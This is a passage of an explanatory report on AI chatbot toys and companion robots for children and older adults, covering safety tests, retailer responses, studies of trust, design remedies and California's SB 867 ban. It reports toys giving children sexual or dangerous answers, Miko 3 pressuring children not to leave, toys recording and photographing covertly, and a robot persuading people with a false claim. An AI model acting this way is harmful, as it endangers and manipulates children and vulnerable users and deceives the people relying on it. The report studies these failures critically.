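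These tests show what the toys can say, but not how often they say it to children. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask about sex as their researchers did, and that the toys answered the same question differently at different times. A risk assessment by Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children (cited in Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). That share depends on the testers' questions, so it could differ in ordinary play.

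The answers also differ in how much danger they add. A five-year-old probably already knows that the knives are in the kitchen but may not know how to light a match, so instructions for lighting one are more worrying.

### How makers and retailers responded

A day after PIRG published the 2025 results, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy then stopped selling all its AI toys, which the U.S. PIRG Education Fund called a direct result of its report. The National (2025) reports that the company changed its Kumma bear after an internal safety audit. The bear was soon back on sale, and when PIRG tested it again, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kink.

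Kumma's improvement seems to have lasted. In PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys, it cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. Alilo also promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG's 2025 tests, but its bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026.

Fixing toys one at a time may not be enough, because new ones are easy to make. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a March 2026 investigation in which PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT. PIRG's researchers also built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major AI platforms in under 15 minutes, with little vetting.

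Retailers began to act in November 2026. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged. Wingfield (2026), in *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*, gives the AI Panda and the Alilo bunny as examples. He writes that the three companies had stopped selling new AI toys for children altogether, but Walmart itself said only that it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements.

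Verghese (2026) reports in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* that on 23 November a coalition of more than 150 groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay, asking them to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed the toys were safe. The coalition had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many were promoted for children as young as three, although their listings had age settings of 16 to 18.

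According to LAist's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026), Amazon then removed most AI chatbot toys from its store and said that brands must now get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares the new rules to the screening Amazon might normally reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. But in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks", that it was unclear how the approvals would work, and that eBay had not followed Amazon's example.

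Removal from Amazon does not show that a particular toy failed a safety test. According to Fairplay, the removed products included toys from Miko and Curio, whose robots had stronger safeguards than Kumma in 2025. Miko points out that PIRG's 2026 report described its safety guardrails as the most consistent. Retailers also remove toys voluntarily, whereas California's moratorium on toys with companion chatbots will be binding.

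### What happens when young children play with the toys

PIRG's researchers asked the questions themselves and tested only what the toys said. A toy's answer can injure a child only if the child asks about something dangerous or the toy brings it up, and the child then understands the answer, believes it and acts on it before an adult steps in. The results are good grounds for calling a toy defective, but they don't show that any child has lit a match by following a toy's instructions.

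In a year-long project called AI in the Early Years, University of Cambridge researchers conducted structured observations of children under six using Gabbo, a talking soft toy made by Curio. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the project as the first systematic study of how toys capable of human-like conversation may influence development up to age five. The researchers also ran an online survey and held focus groups with early-years educators, according to Christ's College, Cambridge.

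Dezeen (2026) reports that the toy Gabbo repeatedly disrupted social and pretend play or responded badly when children showed emotion. One incident began when a five-year-old told the toy "I love you". The researchers recommended tighter regulation and a safety mark for toys that meet a standard.

The worst toys PIRG tested followed a conversation too readily wherever it went, while Gabbo, in the Cambridge study, often failed to follow a child's game or feelings. Fixing one fault could make the other worse. For example, Curio's rocket often answered questions about mature topics by saying it wasn't sure and changing the subject, which is a reasonable response to a question about cocaine but a poor one to a child who says she is sad.

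Gabbo's failures could make it either less or more influential over time. A child might get bored with a toy that can't pretend, or she might adapt her games to what it understands. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and that AI toys often break this rule. A child who adapted to Gabbo would be letting the toy shape her play, even if she never believed anything false it said.

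Observation sessions can't settle this. They are better evidence of how a toy responds to real children than of how it changes them. At least some of the children had a parent with them, and a child alone in her bedroom with a toy she has owned for months may behave differently.

Some experts expect lasting harm. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a US Senate committee that bots that interfere with young children's bonds with their caregivers have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". His prediction is informed, but nobody has yet followed children who grew up with these toys. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) cites a survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age eight, in which 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering it.

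### Companion robots and older people who live alone

There is more evidence from long-term use by older adults, but some of the most striking results come from companies that sell the robots. ElliQ, a tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, starts conversations and offers health coaching. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, 2024) describes its development. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving ElliQ to older residents in 2022, and more than 800 had received one within about a year.

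The agency and the company then announced that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95%. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) repeats the figure and refers to unpublished data. Intuition Robotics published its account of the robot's effectiveness in *The Results Are In* (2023). Both partners had an interest in a good result, since the company sells the robot and the agency had chosen to distribute it.

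The figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that loneliness scores fell by 95% on average, or that 95% of users felt at least a little less lonely. If 95 people in 100 dropped from 12 points to 11 on a loneliness scale and the rest stayed at 12, the average would fall by only 8%. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the robot and how much from joining a programme while pandemic restrictions were easing.

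Some users interacted with the companion robot ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, according to The Robot Report. Such frequent use gives the robot many chances to influence users, but doesn't show whether they take its advice.

Dor Skuler, who runs Intuition Robotics, which sells ElliQ, gives an example of helpful influence in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. A woman repeatedly told ElliQ that she felt unwell, and the robot asked if it could tell a contact she had named. She went to hospital, where doctors treated her for a urinary infection that had become sepsis. This is one case, reported by the seller, but it shows how a robot could connect an isolated person with someone else instead of taking that person's place.

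Hyodol is a cuddly South Korean doll in the shape of a grandchild. Nearly 15,000 are in use in the country, and officials give them to older people who live alone, according to TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*. *Socially Assistive Humanoid Robots* reports on 180 low-income, socially isolated older adults who received one. Their depressive symptoms and health-related quality of life had improved after three months, but the improvement did not last to six months. In a focus group, ten of them described the doll as a valuable companion, especially during the Covid outbreak.

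Fading novelty or changes in the pandemic could explain this pattern. Other research on Hyodol has found less depression and loneliness after six months, so it remains unclear how long the benefits last. Hyodol, the company that makes the doll, includes the study of 180 people in its list of research. A seller may choose which studies to promote, but this one is independent and its findings are not especially flattering.

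In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park compared people who kept the Hyodol doll after long-term use with people who returned it. Any study of long-term influence has to count both groups, because researchers who looked only at those who still had the doll after a year would overestimate how attached people become.

Some owners become very attached to their robots. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives near Seoul, told TaiwanPlus that her Hyodol doll was better than her daughter because it was right beside her and her daughter lived far away. The doll reminds her to eat and take her medicine, sings to her and tells her that it loves her. "When I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt," she said in Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*. *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots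 at home* (Yoon, Lee and Sohn, 2026) also found emotional warmth and attachment among Hyodol users who lived alone.

Bang's situation combines most of the conditions that could strengthen a robot's influence. She is fond of the doll, relies on it every day and has little contact with her family. She had also been severely depressed after back surgery, and the doll seems to have helped her. She might therefore not question a mistaken reminder, though nothing in her story suggests that the doll has misled her.

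A field experiment could use harmless mistakes to measure whether people rely on a robot more after living with it for months. Researchers could give robots to 100 people who live alone and program them to state a wrong closing time for a local shop in the first week, then make similar mistakes after three and six months. Each participant would have a printed card with the right times. A second group would receive their robots shortly before the six-month test. If the long-term owners checked the card less often than the new owners, living with the robot would have increased their reliance on it.

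### When the robot stops working

Attachment also means losing a robot can hurt, as it did the person with dementia who searched for a missing robotic dog. A talking robot can be lost in more ways than a stuffed animal, because it often depends on several organisations. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, families who owned a Kumma had no say in the dispute between the two companies. A toymaker can also go out of business, and a city that lends dolls to older residents can end the scheme. Removing a dangerous toy may still be right, but a child who thinks of it as a friend will need an explanation. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay asked them to warn families who had already bought the toys and to offer refunds.

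For an older owner, losing a doll's practical help could be more dangerous than the emotional loss. Someone who has relied on its medicine reminders for a year may have no other routine for taking their medicine. A provider could reduce this risk by giving notice and arranging a replacement before switching the service off.

Dependence on a toy also gives its seller power over prices. The Alilo bunny's chatbot costs $4.99 a month. A parent whose child loves the bunny may keep paying even if the price goes up. This is a foreseeable risk of subscriptions, not a documented case of a company exploiting a child's attachment.

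### Commercial influence

Some commercial influence is well documented. After each exchange, Miko 3 displayed four suggestions for what to do next. The fourth was sometimes for content that required a subscription of $14.99 a month, such as "Please open Disney Stories", whether or not the family had one. The robot also gave children virtual gems for every day they played. Both techniques are common in phone games. Because the suggestions appeared on a screen, we can't tell from them what would happen if a trusted robot recommended a product in conversation, as Vollmer and colleagues feared.

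When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it answered, "I would feel very sad if you went away." On another occasion, it reacted to a goodbye by making a scared face and shaking its body as if to say no. When a researcher said, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery-rhyme video. Curio's rocket sometimes said goodbye cheerfully, but other times it said "Bummer" and proposed another activity.

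A toy that says it will be sad if a child leaves applies normative pressure, because it gives her a reason to stay that is unrelated to whether staying is good for her. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether Miko's designers had intended the video to keep children playing, and the tests didn't measure whether children stayed longer. In 2026, PIRG found that parents could switch off Miko 3's chatbot entirely. It also found that the robot was less likely to protest when a conversation ended, so the company could evidently sell it without so much pressure.

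### What the robots record

When a child confides in a toy, its software usually sends her words to a company. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the firms that may receive a child's information. Miko's notice says the company "may share some data" with game developers and advertising partners, according to The National.

Some toys collect more data than a family would expect. In 2025, one toy joined in researchers' nearby conversation. In 2026, PIRG found that Curio's rocket and a robotic pet from Ropet listened whenever they were on. The pet also took photographs of a researcher while in a mode meant to prevent this.

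Parents can also have access to what a child tells a toy. Curio encourages them to "monitor conversations" through its controls, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. Monitoring could help a parent catch a dangerous answer, but a six-year-old is unlikely to understand that a secret told to the toy may not stay secret.

Companies also learn from older users. Intuition Robotics says it analyses large amounts of anonymised data when it tests ElliQ's features and develops new content. A company could use such data to find out which reminders help people, or which phrases keep them talking. It could also use what one person confides to sell her something, for example by advertising a funeral plan after she mentions a friend's death. Such targeting remains a possibility, but companies have been documented collecting and sharing the information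 it would require.

### Malicious influence, and cases that involve chatbots

Someone who gained control of a companion robot could exploit its owner's trust. A relative could change a medicine reminder, as Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues warned, or a thief could have the robot ask when its owner will be out. Kumma's owners could already replace its language model through a web page, and some toys on Amazon advertised that they could copy a family member's voice. A robot that spoke in a daughter's voice might be very persuasive to a confused parent.

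Some parts of this threat have precedents. Mattel withdrew Hello Barbie after a public backlash over hacking and privacy. Murray and colleagues also warn that scammers have used copied voices to convince parents that someone had kidnapped their child, but these scams work over the phone, without a toy. The PIRG tests found weak safeguards and unexpected recording but did not find criminals giving orders through a toy.

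The most serious cases of alleged influence involve chatbots without a robot body. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after consulting ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The case is relevant to talking toys because some run on OpenAI models, whose safeguards can weaken in long conversations in a toy as well as in ChatGPT. It does not show how a robot's body affects users, or how a four-year-old or an 80-year-old would respond. A toy may be riskier than a chatbot for a child too young to type, since she only has to talk to it, but a parent in the room can also hear what it says.

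## Whether design can keep trust in line with reliability

Makers of talking toys and companion robots can try to limit over-trust through design. A robot can state its uncertainty, explain its answers or admit its mistakes. Makers can also make it less human-like, offer users a second opinion or require a carer's approval for risky actions. Most tests of these remedies used healthy adults or students, and some used an AI on a screen instead of a robot. Their value to children, isolated older adults and people with dementia is therefore largely inferred.

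*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A good remedy reduces over-reliance without adding much under-reliance. If a warning makes people reject correct and incorrect advice equally often, they trust the robot less but are no better at noticing its mistakes.

### Stating uncertainty

A robot's "I'm not sure" helps a user only if the robot says it mainly when it is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested such hedges in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, where 210 people judged recordings of a puzzle game. In each one, a person described a puzzle piece, and an AI picked a piece and reported back. The AI picked the wrong piece about 64% of the time. Participants said whether they would accept its choice, which they usually couldn't see. Some of the table's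 acceptance rates for right choices are calculated from the published gaps between those rates and the rates for wrong choices.

| What participants received | Accepted wrong choices | Accepted right choices |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges that researchers added to wrong choices | 36% | 74% |
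| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

Well-placed hedges helped a lot, but the researchers used the right answers to place them. When hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, only 69% fell on wrong choices, barely more than the 64% expected from random hedging. When the AI hedged a right choice, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

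A robot can also express doubt through its voice and face. In the electric-circuits experiment by González-Oliveras and colleagues, the Furhat robot sometimes paused, tilted its head and said things like "I might be wrong". When students had first disagreed with the robot, they switched to its answer in 17 of 18 cases (94%) if it seemed certain, 19 of 23 (83%) if neutral and 10 of 14 (71%) if uncertain. The difference between certain and uncertain was significant in the paper's statistical model but not in a simple test on the counts (p is about 0.14).

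The robot varied its certainty only on statements where it was right, so any drop in trust meant students were discounting good advice. Hearing it express doubt also didn't make them more resistant when it later argued for a wrong answer in a neutral tone. The same team later suggested that uncertainty cues could protect students from wrong answers, but this is still a hypothesis.

Signalling uncertainty can even increase trust in a robot. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a street robot that asked passers-by for help when it was uncertain, ten participants said they trusted it more as a result. They may have reasoned that the robot was likely to be right whenever it didn't ask for help, which is sensible only if it asks in the cases where it would otherwise be likely to make a mistake.

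Hedging best suits people who can check the answer, such as an older woman who lives alone but can read a label or ring a pharmacist. The children in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* thought that a chatbot's confidence should match its accuracy, but a preschooler probably needs a plain "ask a grown-up" instead of a probability. Someone with memory loss who asks when to take a pill and hears "I may be wrong about the time" has a new worry they can't settle, unless the robot also directs them to the prescription or calls someone.

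### The cost of hedging everything

A robot that expresses doubt about every answer protects its maker better than its user. Suppose a reminder robot is right 95 times in 100 and hedges every reminder. If people responded as they did to the AI's own hedges in the puzzle experiment, they would follow about 47 of the 95 correct reminders instead of 83, and about two of the five wrong ones instead of three. The hedges would prevent roughly one mistake, but people would ignore 36 more correct reminders. Before rounding, that is about 45 correct reminders ignored for each mistake prevented, so hedging would be worthwhile only if following a wrong reminder did 45 times as much harm as ignoring a correct one. The example only illustrates the trade-off, because the rates come from a puzzle and the drop for right choices is based on only 13 of them.

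A robot that is usually right will struggle to hedge only when it is wrong. Suppose it gives 100 reminders, 5 of them wrong, and it detects 70% of its errors but also mistakenly flags 10% of its correct reminders. On average, it will hedge 3.5 wrong reminders and 9.5 correct ones, so nearly three quarters of its hedges will be misplaced. Users may learn to ignore them. A better design would save warnings for cases where a mistake would be serious.

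People already reject a lot of good AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

### Explaining an answer

An explanation should let users compare the robot's reasons with what they know. "The label on your prescription says five o'clock" is easier to check than "It's time for your tablet".

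Explanations seem to change how often people accept advice more than they help people spot bad advice. The more detailed explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* changed how often people followed correct advice but did not detectably help them reject wrong advice. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 adults looked for a hostile ship among six on a simulated radar screen. An automated aid highlighted the most likely ship and also gave half the participants a written explanation. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but the explanation had little effect on any aspect of performance. Users may not read explanations when a task is demanding.

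Patton and colleagues also cite reviews in which explanations usually did improve performance, but that doesn't prove people became better judges of the advice. If an aid is usually right, an explanation can improve results just by making people follow the aid more often, including when it is wrong.

A robot can also give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer, as the Swedish students found when the robot argued for wrong solutions. An explanation can change whom people blame without clearly changing what they do. Wang and colleagues found this when they had a robot contradict a user's memory of when to take a medicine.

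Naming a source carries a similar risk. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* reports that children trust a chatbot more when it bases its answers on documents it has been given. A child who can't read the document may trust a false reference as much as a real one. Sources are therefore most useful to older adults who can look them up. Someone with memory loss needs the source, such as her prescription, in front of her when the robot speaks.

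A robot could also give reasons why it might be wrong, such as "Your doctor may have changed the dose since I last checked". *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. It proposes using them only when a user's trust is high, so that they don't put people off correct advice. To do this, a companion robot would need a way to estimate how much its user trusts it.

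### Explanations in an evacuation

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested how a robot's explanations affect people who have seen it make mistakes. The study used the virtual evacuation in which a robot gets lost on the way to a meeting room and later points away from a fleeing crowd, but varied the robot's message between groups of about 60 people.

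| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last message, that the robot's exit was closer than the crowd's, doubled the share of people who followed the robot, compared with a plain request. The two exits were equally far away, so a false claim had persuaded people to overlook the mistakes they had seen.

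The researchers also worried that an uninformative reason could sway people. Their results give little support for this, because "because I am a robot" scored only three points higher than the plain request and was not significantly better than no message. The group that saw no message also came from an earlier experiment, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

In a second experiment, a long explanation of where the robot's information about the exits came from persuaded no more people than the short one, and people who heard the long one took 7.5 seconds longer to get out. An evacuation robot should therefore keep its explanations short, though a short explanation can still be false.

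Both experiments took place on a screen, and the Covid pandemic postponed the team's plans to repeat them with physical robots. When the team later ran tests in a real building, nearly everyone followed the robot, so an explanation could not have persuaded many more people to follow it. It would be more useful to test whether a warning such as "I have lost my way" makes people stop following it.

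### Admitting errors

When a robot admits an error, it should tell users what went wrong so that they can rely on it less for that task. But most experiments on apologies test how a robot can regain trust, whether or not it has improved.

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) used a similar virtual evacuation without a crowd. In the emergency, 71% of people followed a robot that had earlier taken a direct route to the meeting room, compared with 24% for a robot that had made the mistake of taking a roundabout route. Apologising or promising to do better straight after the mistake made no significant difference. But when the robot waited until the emergency to apologise or promise, about as many people followed it as followed the robot that had made no mistake. Telling people that its exit was closer also worked, although that exit was about as far away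 as the marked one and participants didn't check.

The robot had regained people's trust without becoming more reliable. The same timing could instead help keep trust in line with reliability. If words have the most effect when people are deciding what to do, a robot that gave the wrong time yesterday should mention that mistake with today's reminder and ask the user to check the label.

The results cover the 319 people who passed a check on what the robot had told them, and exclude the 29% who failed. People with memory loss may be more like the excluded group, so a robot should also report its mistakes to a carer.

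An honest explanation can help restore trust that a robot deserves. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that refused to help at one point because it was rescuing someone else. Half the players were told only "I'm busy", and half were told the reason. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups, then recovered to 7.9 among those who knew the reason and 6.2 among the others. The study measured trust through ratings, and the players needed the robot to put out some of the fires, so the results don't show who would have chosen to rely on it.

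Showing people a robot's limits may work better than telling them. Poelitz and colleagues cite research in which people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the confidence it stated. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes introductory sessions in which new owners see where a robot fails before they use it unsupervised. These sessions could suit older adults and school-age children. A person with dementia might need to repeat the session every few days and might still not remember it.

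### Making a robot less human-like

A robot without a face or human voice may still give social cues that win people's trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, 80 students searched for coded cubes with a robot dog that either found useful ones or mostly failed. The dog also either followed them around and danced when they succeeded, or kept its distance. It later recommended wrong answers to five reasoning puzzles. Among students whose dog had mostly failed, those with an attentive dog followed its wrong answers more often than those with a distant one, and about as often as students whose dog had searched well. The difference between attentive and distant dogs was only just significant (p = .05).

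The dog had no human face and did not speak. Conversely, when Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, made AI advisers look more human-like, people did not conform to them more on average. Designers should probably worry less about whether a robot looks human than about whether its attentiveness hides its mistakes. The dog study suggests using attentive behaviour to maintain workers' trust in a warehouse robot that makes occasional errors, but in a medicine robot this would cover up unreliability.

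A companion robot could be warm when it talks about the grandchildren and plain when it gives a medication dose. This might help lonely adults, who could keep the company they value, and young children, who tend to treat kindness as a sign that an AI is trustworthy. It might not help someone with dementia, who may not notice the change in tone.

### A second opinion

A second adviser can weaken a robot's influence on someone, as one truthful partner weakened the majority's influence in Asch's experiments. Tsuchiya and Baba tested panels of AI advisers, each 70% accurate, on adults who predicted people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices. Participants answered, read the advice and answered again. For the 89 people who had three advisers, the table compares cases where all three agreed with cases where one dissented.

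| | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority | Switched to a right majority |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% → 60% | 90% → 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% → 75% | 54% → 31% |
| Dating | 32% → 65% | 59% → 37% |

The dissenter reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When people had first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were no more accurate with a dissenter than without one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because advisers tend to disagree on harder cases, but it suggests that a dissenting opinion helps only if it comes from someone who knows more about the question.

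For an isolated older adult, that could be a pharmacist on the phone. A second chatbot running on the same language model would be a poor choice because it might repeat the first one's mistakes. Conflicting advice could also confuse someone with dementia. Even healthy adults gained nothing from five advisers who split three to two, and some participants in the study said that disagreement confused them.

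### A carer's approval

Requiring a carer to approve risky actions doesn't depend on the user's memory or judgment, so it best suits young children and people with dementia. It makes less sense for an older adult who thinks clearly and may resent asking a carer for permission.

If a robot needs a carer's approval for each reminder, the carer may approve requests without reading them. A robot that gives two reminders a day would ask a daughter for 730 approvals a year, nearly all of them for correct reminders, and she might soon tap "approve" out of habit. If the robot asked only when someone edited the schedule or the schedule no longer matched the prescription, she might get 20 requests a year and read each one.

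A daughter at work is in much the same position as most participants in the puzzle experiment, who accepted far more wrong choices when they couldn't see the board. An approval request should therefore show the prescription next to the proposed dose, though some mistakes will still get through. The robot also needs a second person to contact, or a correct reminder won't be delivered whenever the daughter is in a meeting.

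### Testing a robot before it goes on sale

A manufacturer cannot predict from these results how its own robot will affect its customers, so it has to test the finished product with the people who will use it. Gul and colleagues call for objective measures of trust and for more research in homes and with older adults who have disabilities. The maker of a reminder robot could recruit people with mild cognitive impairment through memory clinics and isolated people through home-care services.

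The wrong advice in the test must be safe but resemble the real danger. Participants could use a weekly pill organiser that holds coloured tokens and has the correct schedule printed on its lid. The robot would usually tell them the right compartment to empty into a cup, but on some days it would name the wrong one.

The maker would randomly assign participants to use the robot with its safeguards, the same robot without them, or a tablet that gives the same advice in the same voice. Another group would have only the printed schedule, to show how many errors people make without a robot. Boos and colleagues also recommend checking that people noticed and understood a robot's cue, because someone who didn't hear a wrong instruction shouldn't be counted as having resisted it.

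Observers should record which compartment people open and whether they look at the lid, as well as how much they say they trust the robot. They need the physical robot for this because people may base their trust on different things in a simulation. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with a real robot based their trust on its presence and what they saw it do, while those in a virtual version based theirs on how reliable its alerts were.

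A safeguard that works on the first day may fail once its warnings become familiar, so the maker should repeat the test after one month and after three months at home, and report how many people had stopped using the robot.

Staff should tell participants in advance that the robot will sometimes be wrong, but not when. Afterwards, they should show participants each mistake and the correct schedule. A child should take part only if the child agrees and a parent gives permission, and staff should make clear that the robot was wrong and that the child was not being marked. If a participant has dementia, staff should renew consent at each visit and correct any wrong advice before the visit ends. They should also tell the participant's carer about the correction, since the participant might remember the advice and forget that it was wrong.

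### What no failures in 30 people means

Suppose 30 people take the test and none of them follows the most dangerous instruction, which staff have made harmless. At 95% confidence, the exact upper limit on the share of all users who would follow it is still 9.5%. If the share were 10%, there would be about a 4% chance that nobody in a group of 30 would follow it (0.9 to the power of 30).

If the company sells 10,000 robots and a faulty update sends the same instruction to all of them, as many as 950 people could follow it. If the fault reaches only one owner in 100, up to about ten could. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

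| People tested, with no failures | Upper limit on the true rate | Possible cases among 10,000 people who receive the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,590 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

Testing the same 30 people ten times gives less information than testing 300 people once, because a cautious person will probably be cautious every time. A company that tests ten children, ten isolated adults and ten people with dementia also cannot apply the 9.5% limit to each group, because the limit for a group of ten is 26%.

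Comparing two designs also takes more people than most robot experiments have had. If a safeguard cuts the share of people who follow wrong advice from 20% to 10%, the maker would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies could recruit thousands of people with dementia to rule out a rare but serious failure. For the most dangerous actions, preventing the robot from giving the instruction is safer than relying on users to refuse it.

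## Bans, product rules and supervised use

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867, which bans toys with companion chatbots until 2031 rather than relying on children to resist bad advice. Other laws in California and the European Union allow such products but limit what they may do. Most of these rules protect children, and few would help an older adult misled by a companion robot.

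### What SB 867 bans

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It defines a toy as any physical item made, designed or marketed for children under 16 to play with.

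The ban applies only to products that meet both definitions. It doesn't cover PARO, the robotic seal, because PARO doesn't talk, or a chatbot app, because an app isn't a physical product. A stand-alone smart speaker is exempt if it works as a voice assistant, doesn't sustain a relationship and isn't likely to provoke an emotional response. The same assistant would probably lose the exemption if it were built into a toy bear that told children it loved them.

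Nobody may make, sell or exchange these toys, offer them to retailers or hold them for sale. Families may keep the ones they own, though the wording seems to forbid reselling them.

The text gives no start date. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after signing unless they are urgent or set their own date (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867* (2026) lists the bill as non-urgent, so the ban should start on 1 January 2027 and expire exactly four years later. *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) still described it as a future measure on 2 December 2026.

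A draft from the California Legislature (2025) covered toys for children aged 12 or under, a later version covered toys for under-18s, and the final law covers toys for under-16s. Experiments on robot influence don't support any particular age limit. The Plymouth children who conformed to robots were seven to nine years old, while the Swedish students who gave up correct answers had average ages of 16.5 and 17.7.

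Because the final wording includes the word "marketed", a seller can't avoid the ban by listing a toy for ages 16 to 18 while promoting it for three-year-olds, as some sellers on Amazon did.

A toy without a memory is harder to classify, and a court may have to decide. Miko 3 normally remembered nothing from one prompt to the next, so its maker could argue that it can't sustain a relationship. But it told a researcher that it would be sad if they left, which suggests that it is meant to meet social needs.

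Enforcement depends on private lawsuits. Anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order, legal costs and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a toy broke the law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 867* (2026). The bill's final text contains no such limit.

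### The case for a moratorium

Supporters, including Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, want time to write safety standards before these toys become common. Padilla also cited the unsafe answers that toys had given testers. According to his *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, the bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate unanimously.

Children Now, which sponsored the bill, adds in its fact sheet *SB 867* (2026) that a single flaw could affect millions of children at once, especially because updates can change a toy after a family has bought it. This is a good reason to treat AI toys differently from ordinary ones. An update may change a chatbot's answers after it has been tested, while a doll that passed a choking test will still pass it months later.

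Supporters also make three claims about influence, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Young children can't tell AI from a human.** Children Now states this without qualification, which is too broad. Five-year-olds in one experiment knew that a Nao robot had mechanical parts inside, though three-year-olds were unsure.
- **Children trust and follow wrong recommendations.** In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Children Now says that young children often credit conversational AI with human-like knowledge and authority. Experiments partly support this. Children sometimes copied robots' wrong answers about lines, but many also learned to discount a robot that made obvious mistakes. They are most exposed to errors they can't recognise.
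- **Children become emotionally dependent.** The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, cites a survey in which 33% of young people had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships. Supporters also point to a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot. These are serious concerns, but they involve chatbots on screens, and the best-known cases involve teenagers. They reveal little about a four-year-old with a talking bear.

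The argument from unsafe answers is stronger because it doesn't depend on children being unusually suggestible. A toy that explains how to light a match is defective even if only one child in a thousand would try it.

### The case against it

The main objection is that the ban provides no way for a toy to be approved. In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation points out that the ban treats a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one without safeguards, so makers have no reason to compete on safety. California's other toy rules identify a hazard and set a standard that products must meet. The foundation also feared that children would lose useful tutoring tools. It was commenting on an earlier version of the bill. The final law covers only physical products, which should spare most educational software,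 but a tutoring robot that children play with could still be illegal.

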